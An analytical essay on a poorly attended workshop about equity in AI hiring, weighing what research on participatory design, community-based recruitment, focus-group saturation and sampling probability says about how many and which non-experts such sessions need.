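# Low-turnout workshops on AI equity: what research on recruitment and facilitation predicts about asking non-experts how AI should be governed

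## A workshop on AI and fair hiring to which four people came

Public participation in AI governance means asking people who do not build AI systems what they want from those systems and the rules around them. AI governance covers the rules, institutions and decisions that determine how organisations build, release and use AI. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) divides it into layers that run from law to technical standards and certification. AI governance overlaps with AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that do not do what their makers intend. Participation can take the form of a survey, a public meeting or an assembly that meets over several weekends, but it is often an afternoon workshop for about a dozen people.

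Such workshops take much of their method from two older traditions. One of them, participatory design, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked together on the computer systems that threatened to replace or deskill the unions' members. Its principle is that the people who will live with a technology should help design it. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, stress that the learning has to be mutual, with designers finding out how people work and those people finding out what the technology could do.

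In community-based research, researchers plan and carry out a study with a community organisation, usually over years. Much of this research concerns public health. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Participation* cites a definition by Barbara Israel and colleagues in which community members, representatives of organisations and researchers all take an active part in every stage of the work. *At the cross-roads of participatory research and biomarker discovery in autism* lists long-term involvement of all partners among the Israel group's nine principles.

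Workshops in any tradition need people to turn up, and published accounts seldom dwell on the times they don't. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 AI projects that involved participants in some way, and several gave too little detail to show who had recruited the participants or how. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025), a short paper for a conference in Pisa, is an exception. It gives the registration numbers, the contents of the form, the agenda and the no-shows for a workshop that Munarini nearly cancelled. Monique Munarini, a lawyer by training (ADAPT Centre, *Monique Munarini*), was then a doctoral researcher at the University of Pisa. She wrote the paper for other early-career researchers who run workshops with little money or institutional support.

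### The series and its purpose

Munarini held three sessions under the title "How to Think About Equity in the AI Ecosystem?". Fourteen AI practitioners came to the first. The other two were for young people, whom she chose because they will live longest with the effects of automated hiring. Four came to one and eleven to the other. She wanted to combine practitioners' knowledge of AI systems with affected people's knowledge of being subject to them, since in her view the two groups seldom meet. The practitioners and young people attended separate sessions, and Munarini combined the results afterwards.

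Munarini (2026) writes in her doctoral thesis, *Equity beyond metrics*, that the practitioners came from FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in automated hiring. FINDHR also held its own participatory sessions. WIDE+'s *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026) reports what transparency, feedback and human oversight the participants in those sessions expected from hiring tools.

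Munarini chose hiring because so much else in a person's life depends on having a job, and because AI hiring tools already had a bad record. Amazon's hiring algorithm, the best-known case, had learned from past data to mark down applications from women.

"Equity" in the title refers to meaningful access to the resources a person needs to belong to a community. Munarini (2024) proposed this definition in *Equitable AI Audits*, written with James Brusseau and Lorenzo Angeli. The paper ties fairness to the process and equity to the outcome. For example, an employer who gives every applicant the same timed video interview treats them all alike but may still shut out someone with a speech impairment.

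She wanted the workshops to turn this definition into indicators for judging AI audits, the formal checks of whether a system meets a rule or standard. *Practicing equity in the AI ecosystem* (Munarini, 2025) sets out this plan, with the EU's AI Act as the law in question. The Act requires conformity assessments of high-risk systems, including an evaluation for bias. But as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* points out, it gives no detailed procedure or benchmark for evaluating fairness, a gap that such indicators could fill.

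### Recruitment

Munarini set loose conditions for joining the session that went wrong. It was aimed at people aged roughly 18 to 35 who identified with a group that may face discrimination in hiring and were not AI experts. A youth-led association that works on civic participation, human rights and education advertised the event on its website and social media, and both Munarini and the association posted about it on LinkedIn and Instagram. The association also helped find a free room at a partner research centre. Recruiting this way is not unusual, since most of the recruitment that Kim and colleagues found in their 37 projects went through organisations, and social media was another common route.

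Ten people registered, from both the Global North and poorer parts of the world. They had backgrounds in business, law, computer science, engineering, political science and charity work. The rule about expertise excluded only people with professional or technical training in AI, so computer scientists and engineers without that training still counted as non-experts.

The registration form asked for five things:

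- gender identity, generation and similar basic facts
- a rating of one's own AI expertise from 1 to 5
- professional background
- whether the person belonged to a vulnerable or marginalised group, in their own definition
- what they understood by equity

Instead of a name, people gave an identifier, which could be initials, a colour or a nickname. They had to remember it because Munarini planned to use it to sort them into groups. The form did not ask for an email address or telephone number. Munarini was inviting people to criticise technologies that may already profile or monitor them, and she thought that asking for contact details would put off the people she most wanted to hear from. Without those details, she could not send reminders. She now suggests calendar files or an anonymous RSVP tool as ways to protect privacy and lose fewer people.

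Munarini had a free room, some posts and a partner's goodwill, and neither the participants nor the association received any money. By contrast, *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from automated decisions, used professional recruiting firms to find twelve people for each of five workshops in four countries, with a planned spread of age, income, education and digital literacy. The organisers paid participants at or above the local living wage.

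### The agenda

The plan added up to 115 minutes, and each part prepared people for the next.

The workshop began with a ten-minute talk by Munarini on AI hype, the habit of reaching for technical fixes to social problems, companies that use talk of ethics to escape regulation, and bias in algorithms. Her examples included job advertisements that an automated system had targeted by gender stereotype. For balance, she described a chatbot that a South African civil society organisation had designed with its intended users. She also introduced "Question Zero", which is whether a given setting needs an AI system at all. Ten minutes is short for this much material, and the 2019 workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* set aside about one of their three hours for a presentation on AI and questions about it.

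Munarini then spent fifteen minutes on an icebreaker about ethical questions in AI, using ideation cards, which are printed prompts that help a group start talking. The group had five minutes afterwards to discuss what had come up.

The equity exercise also took fifteen minutes. For the first five, everyone worked alone and wrote examples from recruitment on sticky notes, such as an unpaid internship, software that filters out foreign names, or an adjustment for an applicant who discloses a disability. On each note they wrote whether they thought the example was equitable, which group it affected (such as international students or people with caring duties), and whether it had happened to them. For the remaining ten minutes, groups of three to seven placed the notes along a line from "no equity" to "equity" on a large sheet of paper and argued about where they belonged. Munarini wanted to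 see where her definition worked and where it fell short.

The main task lasted fifty minutes and followed a five-minute break for coffee and pastries. Munarini had invented a recruitment company, La Dolce Vita, and a hiring tool for it, ARIA, modelled on the Amazon case. Participants had to write indicators for ARIA. An indicator in these workshops is a "point of action", a sentence naming a person or role and the action they should take, such as a personnel manager who should review the rejected applications flagged by the system. The groups attached each indicator to a stage of the hiring process, from Question Zero through the candidate search and the shortlist to the final choice. They also discussed whom it addressed and what it would reveal, such as bias or a lack of oversight. The session ended with fifteen minutes of presentations and general discussion.

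With ten people there would have been two or three groups, each with something to report to the others.

### The day itself

One person was in the room at the starting time. Munarini considered cancelling the session but extended the welcome instead. Over the next forty minutes, three more people came in, two of whom had not registered.

Ten people registered for the workshop and four came, but two of those four had never signed up. Only two of the ten registrants therefore attended, a rate of 20 per cent. The other two attendees presumably heard about the event some other way or decided late, and without them the session would have been a conversation between three people, including the organiser. The registration form did not collect addresses, so Munarini could not send reminders, nor could she ask the eight absent registrants why they stayed away, which would have been the best evidence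 of what had gone wrong.

Munarini dropped the small groups and ran the icebreaker and both exercises as a single conversation among all four participants. They talked at length about their own experiences, what they hoped to do for a living, and how they saw the tools that might stand in their way. She could explain a concept to whoever needed it and leave room for people's feelings about AI. She also found it easier to take notes than in the larger sessions. It is unclear how she made up the forty minutes lost to waiting. If the room was free for only two hours, the wait used up a third of that time, and the fifty minutes for indicators would have been hard to keep.

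*Facilitating Democracy* (Dahl and Svanæs, 2020) defines a facilitator in participatory design as the person responsible for planning and leading the activities and reporting the results. Munarini did all of that, and she had also helped recruit the participants, given the introductory talk and written the definition discussed at the workshop.

### What Munarini concludes, and on what evidence

Her central lesson is that "diversity in participation matters more than the number of attendees". The four participants differed in gender identity, profession and part of the world, and she attributes the quality of the discussion to these differences and to their interest in the subject. She considers the session a success on its own terms. One of the four helped her run the next one.

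The paper makes this point in a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the value of a discussion does not rise in proportion to the number of people in it. Hardly anyone would deny this, since a fortieth participant probably adds less than a fourth. The strong version is that variety matters more than numbers. Supporting it would require separating the effects of the two, and Munarini's sessions do not allow that. The practitioners' session and the four-person session differed in size, but also in who came, how much Munarini recorded and whether a larger event hosted them. The four participants were both few and varied, so if their conversation was good, we cannot tell which of the two made it so.

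Her own account is the only evidence for that last point. She recorded all of the practitioners' discussion, but with the young people she recorded only the final presentations so that they could speak freely about personal matters. She believes this helped, but it leaves her notes as the only record of the part of the session she values most. She reports no questionnaire or other feedback from the four. This is a limited criticism, since she offers the paper as a reflection on method and says it is not a universal model.

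Reflecting on one's own sessions is an accepted way to learn about facilitation, and it can be fairly strict. Dahl and Svanæs searched the transcripts and debriefing notes of their own health-care projects for moments when their actions might have weakened the less powerful group. They graded these moments from 1 to 3 and analysed three in depth. Munarini had less material, and her account is better on what an organiser can do when nobody comes than on what the people who eventually came contributed.

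Four is not an absurd number for this kind of work either. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes three workshops in which nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit lending platform, took part for $20 each. Because of clashing schedules, the organisers could not always get the mix of expertise they wanted in a session. But those nine worked for one organisation and met online during the working day, so getting them to attend was a matter of scheduling. Munarini was asking strangers to give up an afternoon or an evening.

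Munarini left the systematic analysis of the workshop data and the indicators to a later publication, which appears to be her thesis, completed in 2026. In its abstract, she reports that she developed a set of eight equity indicators from the practitioners' session and the youth workshops together, and applied them to four existing third-party audits. She calls the young people's contribution essential, "despite challenges in participation and continuity". The full text is under embargo until 4 May 2029, so outsiders cannot yet check how much the eight indicators draw on the four-person session.

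People who study participation would disagree about what went wrong that day, and some would say that little did. Munarini thinks a small group is enough if its members are varied. Many community-based researchers would look at the months before the event, because they think turnout depends on relationships the organiser has already built. Advocates of citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group hears evidence and makes recommendations, would choose participants by lot and pay them, so that the result depends less on who happens to see a post and have a free afternoon. Others would ask what the ten registrants thought the workshop would lead to, because they think people take part when they can see that their answers count.

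## The view that a small, varied group is enough

UTOPIA, probably the best-known project in the history of participatory design, had five participants who were not researchers, all graphic workers, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. In the early 1980s they worked with computer scientists and social researchers on tools for laying out newspaper pages. The software never became a commercial product, but the methods lasted. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues who all took part in the project, traces to it the now common practice of involving users from the start and letting them try a cardboard mock-up of a product before anyone programs it. The influence of a project with only five such participants is a reason to doubt that four people are too few to learn from.

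### What the researchers learned from a few workers

UTOPIA grew out of a decade of union research. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, decided to do its own research on computers in the workplace. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call this the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers taking part. Under the original, conventional plan, two researchers and two union staff would investigate some planning and control systems, and the local unions at four workplaces would act as reference groups. But Pelle Ehn, who later led UTOPIA, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union's people could not apply the findings to their daily work. The project then reversed the roles, so that groups of union members at each workplace chose the problems and the researchers helped them.

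These groups started from problems that every worker in the plant knew about, and sought technical knowledge when a problem required it. One group assessed a production information system that the company was still developing. Another proposed a way to reorganise a main assembly line. The best-known result was a 1975 national agreement between the union and employers' federations. It required managers to tell shop stewards about new computer systems before putting decisions into effect, in language that non-specialists could understand.

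A Swedish project called DEMOS worked in a similar way at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The state railway wanted to introduce a system that broke repairs down into steps as small as fetching a tool or removing a cotter pin. In March 1976 the local union set up a group of fourteen and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings, which is the worry a questionnaire would have recorded at that point. After discussion, the workers and researchers agreed that the timings mattered less than the risk that the system would take the skill out of the job. The workers eventually designed an alternative in which everyone would learn every task and teams would plan their own work.

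UTOPIA's researchers called this process mutual learning. They first tried to communicate with the graphic workers through data-flow diagrams, which didn't work. Communication improved when they built mock-ups with a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and projected slides for the screen. The workers could then lay out a page as if the machine already existed, and so show skills they would have struggled to describe.

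This kind of learning takes many hours with each person, which a research team can manage with five people but not with five hundred. A larger sample would not have made up for fewer hours per person, because at the start neither the researchers nor the participants knew which questions to ask.

### Where the participants came from

The organisers of these projects worked with unions, so they did not have to recruit strangers. The Norwegian groups consisted of union members at their own workplaces, and the Örebro union set up its own group. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin 2011) describes UTOPIA as a close collaboration with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, which appointed representatives from four countries to follow the work. About fifteen people took part, including the researchers. State bodies provided most of the money, and an earlier version of the paper (Lundin 2005) also lists the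 union as a funder.

It is harder to say how many people took part in working time. *Participatory Design Projects* (Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar, 1992) reviewed ten projects, including UTOPIA. Most of the groups met every week or two during regular working hours, in or near the workplace, but the terms varied. A Canadian university project paid for temporary staff to cover for participating secretaries. Nurses in a Norwegian hospital and office workers in a Finnish ministry could attend during working hours but still had to do all their usual work.

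That review does not include the metalworkers' project, whose groups met for two or three hours at least twice a week, with homework in between. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* mentions "off-duty workers" in the Scandinavian projects from 1970 onwards, so some of the metalworkers may have given up their own time.

If they did, they had reasons that a stranger reading a LinkedIn post lacks, because their jobs were at stake and they knew the other people in the group. Ehn draws on the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard's idea that workers become a collective when they work close together, under similar conditions, and see their problems in a similar way. A metalworker who skipped a meeting would probably have met the others at work the next day. Munarini's registrants had signed up with a nickname, so nobody could have asked them afterwards why they hadn't come.

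Even unions did not always supply willing participants. Kari Thoresen, who ran one of the Norwegian projects in the review, told Clement and colleagues that unions generally preferred a seat on the steering committee to the practical work. Still, the organisers of the founding projects could recruit from an existing membership, and as far as the published accounts show, they never held a session that nobody attended. Their experience is good evidence of what a few participants can do, but almost no evidence of how to recruit them.

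UTOPIA's five graphic workers spoke for a union with tens of thousands of members as well as for themselves. From 1977, Swedish law required employers to negotiate with unions before making major changes to production, so when the project published its requirements for new systems in 1983, unions could use them in bargaining. The four people at Munarini's workshop had no such organisation to support them.

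UTOPIA's five participants were also not varied, since they all came from a single skilled craft. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) argues that the project supported that craft at the expense of women and unskilled men. Göransdotter (2024) similarly concludes that the union's strategy amounted to keeping unskilled workers out of the trade by designing tools for experts. Bjerknes and Bratteteig give the example of the female typists who keyed in journalists' typewritten copy, and whose work would disappear once the journalists had computers. Two writers suggested in 1983 that the typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig find it hard to see that this idea affected the work agreements the project approved. People around the project knew about the typists' problem, but the participants who shaped the design did not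 share it.

The Scandinavian record therefore supports only half of Munarini's view. It shows that a few people can be enough to design with, and the typists' case shows what can happen when they are all alike.

### Why people in different positions know different things

Munarini's reason for wanting variety comes from feminist theory. Munarini cites the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who helped develop standpoint theory. Its central claim is that people's place in society affects what they can know, and that some things are easier to see from a disadvantaged position.

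In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), Harding argues that every inquiry starts with some questions that seem worth asking and some facts that seem too obvious to mention. People whom an institution serves well have little reason to look into how it works, but those it serves badly have to learn its rules to get by, and they find out where the rules fail. Research that starts from their lives will therefore raise questions that others miss. Harding also asks researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence, which she thinks makes research more objective. She does not conclude that all opinions are equally good.

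Collins's best-known example, in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), is Black women who worked as servants in white American households. They saw the family's life up close without belonging to it, and went home to communities their employers knew very little about. Collins calls this the position of an "outsider within". She also thinks that every group's knowledge is partial, including that of the disadvantaged, and that groups therefore need to talk to each other.

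For a workshop on hiring, this means that a fourth participant from a new position may add more than a fortieth from a familiar one. A recruiter working from a shortlist does not see the applicants the software removed. An applicant with care duties knows what it is like to be offered an interview just as school ends. Some of the indicators from Munarini's workshops seem to reflect this kind of knowledge. One would let candidates take the same interview in different formats, and another would require hiring platforms to explain how a game can measure someone's ability to learn.

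But the theory fits automated hiring less well than domestic service. The servants could watch the household at work, while a rejected applicant usually sees only a form and a refusal, and may have no way of knowing whether software made the decision, let alone why. People can know from experience that something is wrong without knowing what it is, which is a good reason for Munarini's decision to combine what young people said with what practitioners know about the systems.

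Standpoint theory also gives organisers a reason to invite people from different groups, but no reason to think that a group of four, with one person from each, is enough. Harding treats a standpoint as something people achieve through reflection and often through political struggle, not something they have automatically because of who they are. Collins writes about knowledge that Black women built together over generations. One person who ticks "migrant" on a registration form may have thought hard about migration and hiring, or may never have discussed them with another migrant.

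### How quickly new themes run out

Qualitative researchers judge whether they have heard from enough people by looking for saturation, the point at which further interviews or groups bring up almost no new themes. Until recently they had little evidence about when to expect it. One team reviewed 62 textbooks and found that 42 gave no guidance on how many focus groups a study needs, while the others gave numbers from 2 to 40.

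In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2016) analysed 40 focus groups with African American men in Durham, North Carolina, about how they look after their health and seek care. They recorded the group in which each theme first appeared, then repeated the count with the groups in random order. The first group produced 64 per cent of all the themes. Two to three groups were enough to find over 80 per cent, and three to six were enough to find 90 per cent.

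This looks encouraging for anyone who may never hold a second or third session, but a focus group usually has more than four people. *How Many Interviews Does It Take to Assess A Project?* (2016), a post from NNLM, a US network of medical libraries, summarises a related study in which the groups averaged eight people. It took two to four of these groups, or roughly 16 to 32 people, to reach 80 per cent. Eight individual interviews did as well, which suggests that fewer people can be enough if each has more time. But Munarini's session had only four people, and her 115-minute plan would have given each of them less than half an hour even without the introductory talk and the coffee break.

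The Durham participants were also similar to one another. *Riddle me this*, FHI 360's account of its own study, limits the figures to "a relatively homogeneous population" and adds that they apply to each sub-population separately. Similar people tend to raise similar points, so new themes soon run out. Munarini wanted a group whose members would each raise something the others had not thought of. If she succeeded, her session was far from saturation when it ended. An organiser therefore cannot use the Durham figures to defend a varied group of four.

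Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, come closest to testing the effect of variety. They used ten focus groups from a project on preventing diabetes among South Asian adults in Atlanta. The organisers had separated the participants by sex and age, so each group contained only men or only women, all either under 40, or 40 and over. Hennink and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of saturation, one reached when further groups raise no new issues, and the other when further groups add nothing to the researchers' understanding of an issue already raised.

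The list filled up quickly. The first group produced 60 per cent of the 50 issues, the first two 84 per cent and the first four 94 per cent, and nothing new appeared after the sixth. Understanding took longer. Everyone agreed from the beginning that healthy food did not taste good, and later groups had nothing to add. Barriers to exercise were more complicated:

| Group | What it added about barriers to exercise |
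|---|---|
| Younger men | education comes before physical activity |
| Older women | little awareness of benefits apart from weight loss |
| Older men | the weather, and the difficulty of keeping up a routine |
| Younger women | the need for someone to go with them, and no encouragement from the family |

Many issues were fully understood at the fifth group, when all four types of participant had taken part. The number of people who had discussed an issue made no clear difference, since an issue could be fully understood at that point whether nine people had discussed it or 51. This is the best evidence here for Munarini's strong claim that variety matters more than numbers. Another group of younger men, for example, would probably not have mentioned needing someone to go with them to an exercise class.

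Hennink and colleagues got their variety from several groups, each made up of similar people, and recommend two groups of each type, so their work is not evidence for stopping at four people. Two characteristics with two values each make four types, and therefore eight groups. Munarini's form listed migration status, race, disability, gender identity and socioeconomic background as examples of what might place someone in a marginalised group. Even if each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations and, by the same rule, 64 groups. Running 64 workshops would be impractical, and an organiser could reasonably pick the one or two differences that matter most for hiring. Even so, four people can cover very little of the possible variety.

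A varied sample may not always need so many groups. Hennink and colleagues cite a study by Michaela Coenen and others, who sought out a wide range of patients and found nothing new after five focus groups. That team defined saturation differently, so the number is hard to compare with the one from Durham, but it is still well above a single group.

The kind of issue also matters. In Atlanta, 29 of the 30 issues from the first group were concrete, such as the taste of food or the cost of ingredients. The researchers needed at least five groups before they felt they understood abstract issues, such as denial or cultural expectations, and they never fully understood cultural expectations. Equity and belonging, the subjects of Munarini's workshop, are more like cultural expectations than like the taste of food. All this evidence comes from health research, so the exact numbers may not apply to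 AI, but the general pattern probably does, because it depends on how people talk in groups and not on the topic.

### The chance of hearing a minority view

Saturation figures are percentages of the themes that came up at some point in the study, so they leave out any concern that nobody mentioned. Basic probability gives a rough idea of how often a concern will go unmentioned.

Suppose that a share *q* of a population holds some view, and that an organiser draws *n* people from it at random. The chance that any one of them does not hold the view is 1 − *q*. The chance that none of them holds it is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one does is

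1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The table gives the results for Munarini's two youth sessions, of four and eleven people, and for a larger event with 40.

| Share of the population holding the view | 4 people | 11 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 68% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 69% | 98.5% |
| 10%, but holders speak up only half the time | 19% | 43% | 87% |
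| 2% | 8% | 20% | 55% |

A group of four people will nearly always include someone who holds a view that half the population shares, but it has about a two in three chance of missing a view that one person in ten holds. Many of the concerns an equity workshop looks for are of this rarer kind because they belong to minorities.

People may attend a workshop without voicing their view, as the fourth row shows. This could favour small groups if people speak more freely in them. Four people who always speak up give a 34 per cent chance of hearing a view held by one person in ten. Eleven people give a lower chance only if those who hold the view speak up less than about 38 per cent of the time. How often they speak up depends largely on the facilitator.

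Choosing participants deliberately helps much more. Suppose one applicant in six has a disability, and 60 per cent of disabled applicants share a concern about video interviews that nobody else has. Then 10 per cent of all applicants have the concern, and four people drawn at random have a 34 per cent chance of including at least one who does. Inviting a single disabled applicant gives a 60 per cent chance, about the same as drawing nine people at random. This is the best mathematical argument for a small, varied group. It works if the organiser knows in advance which differences matter and can find the right people, but it does not help with concerns in a group the organiser never thought to invite.

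Munarini tried to recruit a varied group, but she had to take whoever came. Two of the four participants had not registered, so she could not have picked them for what they would add. The group's variety depended a good deal on luck, and an organiser who copies her method may get four people with similar backgrounds.

Self-selection makes these figures less certain, because the formula assumes people are drawn at random and Munarini's participants chose to come. If people with the one-in-ten view are twice as likely as others to turn up, the chance of having at least one among four rises from 34 to 55 per cent. If they are half as likely, it falls to 19 per cent. Either could be true here, since someone whom a hiring tool has treated badly may be keener than most to talk about it, or may be tired of the subject. Friends who come together often think alike, so they are likely to add less variety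 than two people drawn separately. Drawing participants by lot would make the formula more accurate, provided that those drawn agree to come.

### Whether a concern exists and how common it is

A supporter of small groups can accept every figure in the table and still argue that it measures the wrong thing. Unlike pollsters, designers who use participatory methods want to find out what could go wrong with a system and what would make it better, and one person can be enough for that. If one applicant explains that a timed video interview is impossible for someone who stammers, the problem exists even if thirty-nine other participants don't stammer.

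UTOPIA's researchers made the same kind of claim for their own work, calling it a "single demonstration example" (quoted in Lundin). It showed that newspapers could bring in computers without graphic workers losing their skills. One person can show that a problem exists in the same way that one case can show that something is possible.

Four people cannot show how common a problem is. If one of four randomly chosen applicants reports a problem, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the population with that problem runs from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The uncertainty is even greater when participants are self-selected. Munarini does not claim to have measured how common any problem is, so the criticism does not apply to her on this point.

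The reply works well for design, where a team can often fix a problem without knowing how many people have it. It works less well for governance, because regulators and auditors have limited time and money and have to decide which problems to deal with first. Sometimes they have to choose between two groups whose interests conflict, as those of the graphic workers and the typists did. The number of people affected is not enough to decide such cases, since a rare harm may be grave, but it is hard to decide fairly without any idea of how many people are on each side.

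The indicators that Munarini wanted for AI audits fall somewhere between design and governance. One person's experience is enough reason to add an indicator, and if it matters to hardly anyone, the auditor has lost only a little time. Leaving out an indicator because nobody mentioned it is much riskier. Even if four applicants are drawn at random and all speak freely, a concern that a quarter of applicants share will go unmentioned almost one time in three.

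## The view that turnout depends on relationships built beforehand

UTOPIA's researchers could recruit through a union that graphic workers already belonged to. Researchers who work in a neighbourhood or village often have no such organisation to recruit through, and those in the community-based tradition spend months getting to know people before asking them to take part. They see low turnout mostly as a sign that people didn't know the organiser.

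Munarini's own workshops give this view some support. The fourteen practitioners came from the FINDHR project, so they already had a connection to one another. Four young people came in response to a notice from someone most of them had presumably never met. The comparison is loose because the sessions also differed in other ways.

### What makes a group a community

Barbara Israel and colleagues set out the principles of this tradition in a 1998 review of public health research. Researchers should:

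- treat the community as a unit of identity, meaning a group whose members feel that they belong together
- build on the strengths and resources the community already has
- work with the community as a partner in every phase of the research
- combine gaining knowledge with taking action, so that all partners benefit
- learn from the community as well as teach it, and pay attention to inequalities of power
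- work in cycles, going back to earlier steps as they learn more
- think of health as well-being, and look at its social causes
- share the results with all partners

They added a ninth principle, long-term commitment, later.

Munarini's workshop does not fit the first principle well. There are millions of people aged 18 to 35 who may face discrimination in hiring, and most of them will never meet. Munarini valued the variety among her registrants, but it also meant that they were not a community in Israel's sense and that none of them could bring the others along.

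The youth association was the nearest thing to a community, but it helped with publicity and the room, while Munarini designed the exercises. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan described the alternative at a 2024 meeting, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She had moved from participatory design to community-based participatory design, in which community members share decisions from the start. Otherwise, she said, researchers tend to settle the important questions before asking community members for input.

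Munarini also had difficulty sharing the results. She had no addresses for the people who had signed up, so she could reach them only through the association or another public post.

### Months of work before the first session

*Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) describes how much preparation went into two series of workshops in Chicago. The first series, on health, involved thirteen Black residents of a centre for older people, all with incomes under $20,000 a year. Members of the research team first spent several months volunteering there, handing out food and going to community meetings. They planned the five weekly workshops with the centre's service coordinator, paid participants for each one, and changed the activities in response to residents' comments.

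The residents had reasons for caution that a friendlier notice would not have removed. Some remembered a time when Northwestern University used Black people in its studies while its hospital denied them equal treatment. Others had taken part in research by local universities and never heard from the researchers again. Even after the months of volunteering, several distrusted the survey questions about health and income.

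Some also disliked the workshop itself. The markers and coloured pencils reminded them of primary school, and they wondered whether the researchers thought they couldn't put their ideas into words. The researchers asked them to suggest ideas without worrying about cost or feasibility, which made little sense to people whose health problems came largely from a lack of money. One of their designs was a petition to the housing authorities. Harrington and colleagues conclude that the design workshop is a middle-class format that assumes a certain kind of education. Munarini's session also relied on sticky notes and printed cards, though people with backgrounds in law and engineering were probably used to them.

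In the second series, researchers asked residents of two poorer neighbourhoods about the technology their city was buying. They first spent several months with community leaders and wrote the research plan with them, and the partner organisations then recruited participants. Fourteen people came to the first workshop and 41 to the second. Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of partners at the second, which is plausible, but the workshops were also in different neighbourhoods.

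The partners advertised online, in print and by word of mouth, much as Munarini and the association did. But about half of the people leading the small groups were community leaders, so a resident who saw the notice might well know someone who would be there. One participant at the second workshop said that people will talk to a face they know and say no to a stranger at the door.

Residents at both workshops asked the lead researcher where she had grown up and which part of Chicago she lived in. Later they asked her for favours, such as campus tours, a talk at a church and help at a food pantry. Some residents in the health workshops said they had joined to support a young Black woman in higher education. In *Reflections on Researcher Identity and Power*, Muhammad, Wallerstein and colleagues (2015) likewise treat the researcher's own position as an influence on the process and results of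 community-based research.

Academics rarely write about how they build these relationships. One exception is *Strangers at the Gate* (2015), in which Christopher Le Dantec and Sarah Fox describe how they gained access to a community. Kim and colleagues cite it and two other works to support the claim that a researcher's relationships and institution affect who takes part, how much participants trust the researcher, and even which questions the researcher asks. Harrington and colleagues adopt Le Dantec's idea that researchers have to show commitment as well as form relationships, which for them meant staying around after the workshops.

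The older residents may have come because they were paid or because they already lived at the centre, so this doesn't prove that the volunteering increased turnout.

### Using the community's own meetings

Some communities already have their own way of discussing things together, and a workshop can disrupt it. *Being Participated*, by Winschiers-Theophilus, Chivuno-Kuria and colleagues, describes work with Herero villagers in eastern Namibia on a computer system for storing local knowledge, for example about herbs and livestock. The elders had always passed this knowledge on in person, but many young people had moved to towns.

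The team gained entry through the kinship ties of one researcher, who had grown up in one of the villages and still had relatives there. They first went to the village elder, whose consent they needed, and brought in other villagers only on their second visit. His kinship ties also limited what the researcher could do, because the village expected a man of his age to listen to his elders and not question them.

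Earlier research by Winschiers-Theophilus found that brainstorming and similar methods did not suit the way Namibian groups talk. The team therefore relied heavily on the villagers' own meetings, in which elders and a few younger people sit in a circle to exchange news and make decisions. Sometimes the researchers played a recording of the elder to start the discussion. The villagers almost completely ignored the researchers and, to the team's surprise, began discussing how their own knowledge worked. They also stressed that the team should record only narrators whom people could trust.

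Individual interviews went less well. While each woman went about her daily tasks, one researcher filmed, another asked questions and a third took notes. Every woman ended the interview herself, saying she had other things to do. The team suspected that the cameras, the strangers or the presence of a male relative of the village had made the women uneasy.

The researchers also spent a lot of time waiting, often without knowing whether a session would take place, because the villagers were busy. They came to accept that the community set the timetable. Munarini's forty-minute wait would have been normal there, but she had only one session, while the Namibian team kept coming back for two or three days at a time.

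For a workshop on hiring, the equivalent might be an hour at one of the youth association's regular meetings, which people would attend anyway. The organiser would have to accept how the group usually runs its discussions. In the Namibian meetings, the elders did most of the talking, and people of lower rank were not expected to give their opinions in public. An association's most active members might dominate in the same way.

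### How AI projects find participants

Few AI projects go to such lengths. Kim and colleagues sorted their 37 projects by how they had recruited people, and many had used more than one route:

| Route | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 22 | advocacy groups, universities, employers |
| Media and online platforms | 17 | social media, posters, radio, crowdwork sites |
| Personal networks | 10 | word of mouth, volunteering, cold emails |
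| Events | 6 | conferences, training sessions, village meetings |

Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did so in five. In the rest, the distinction was blurred or the papers did not make it clear. Only 14 projects recruited people about whom a system makes decisions, like Munarini's job applicants, while 24 recruited people who would use the system.

Kim and colleagues then interviewed five researchers for an hour each. All five said they relied heavily on personal networks. This is weak evidence of how common the habit is, because Kim and colleagues found them the same way, by writing to ten researchers they already knew of. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also spoke to no community groups. The five researchers' accounts of their own attempts are more useful.

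The interviewees had mixed results when they approached organisations that did not know them. Some approaches got no answer, and others led to short or disappointing collaborations. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a project. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of money from an unknown organisation can look like "weird marketing research". The interviewees had better luck when they could point to earlier projects, mentioned payment early and explained what that particular group would contribute. One good contact could also lead to many more, as it did for an interviewee who worked with an organisation that coordinated other community groups.

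The obstacles they described would be familiar to Munarini:

- **Money.** Funders are less generous to this kind of work than to defence, and the partner organisation needs paying too. Gloria Washington of Howard University told the National Academies meeting that a shortage of money to pay participants had also made it harder to win their trust.
- **Time.** Partnerships bring extra meetings, pilot tests and legal questions. One interviewee left out a whole group of people because including them might have added years to the study.
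- **Trust.** Researchers inherit whatever their university has done to a community in the past.
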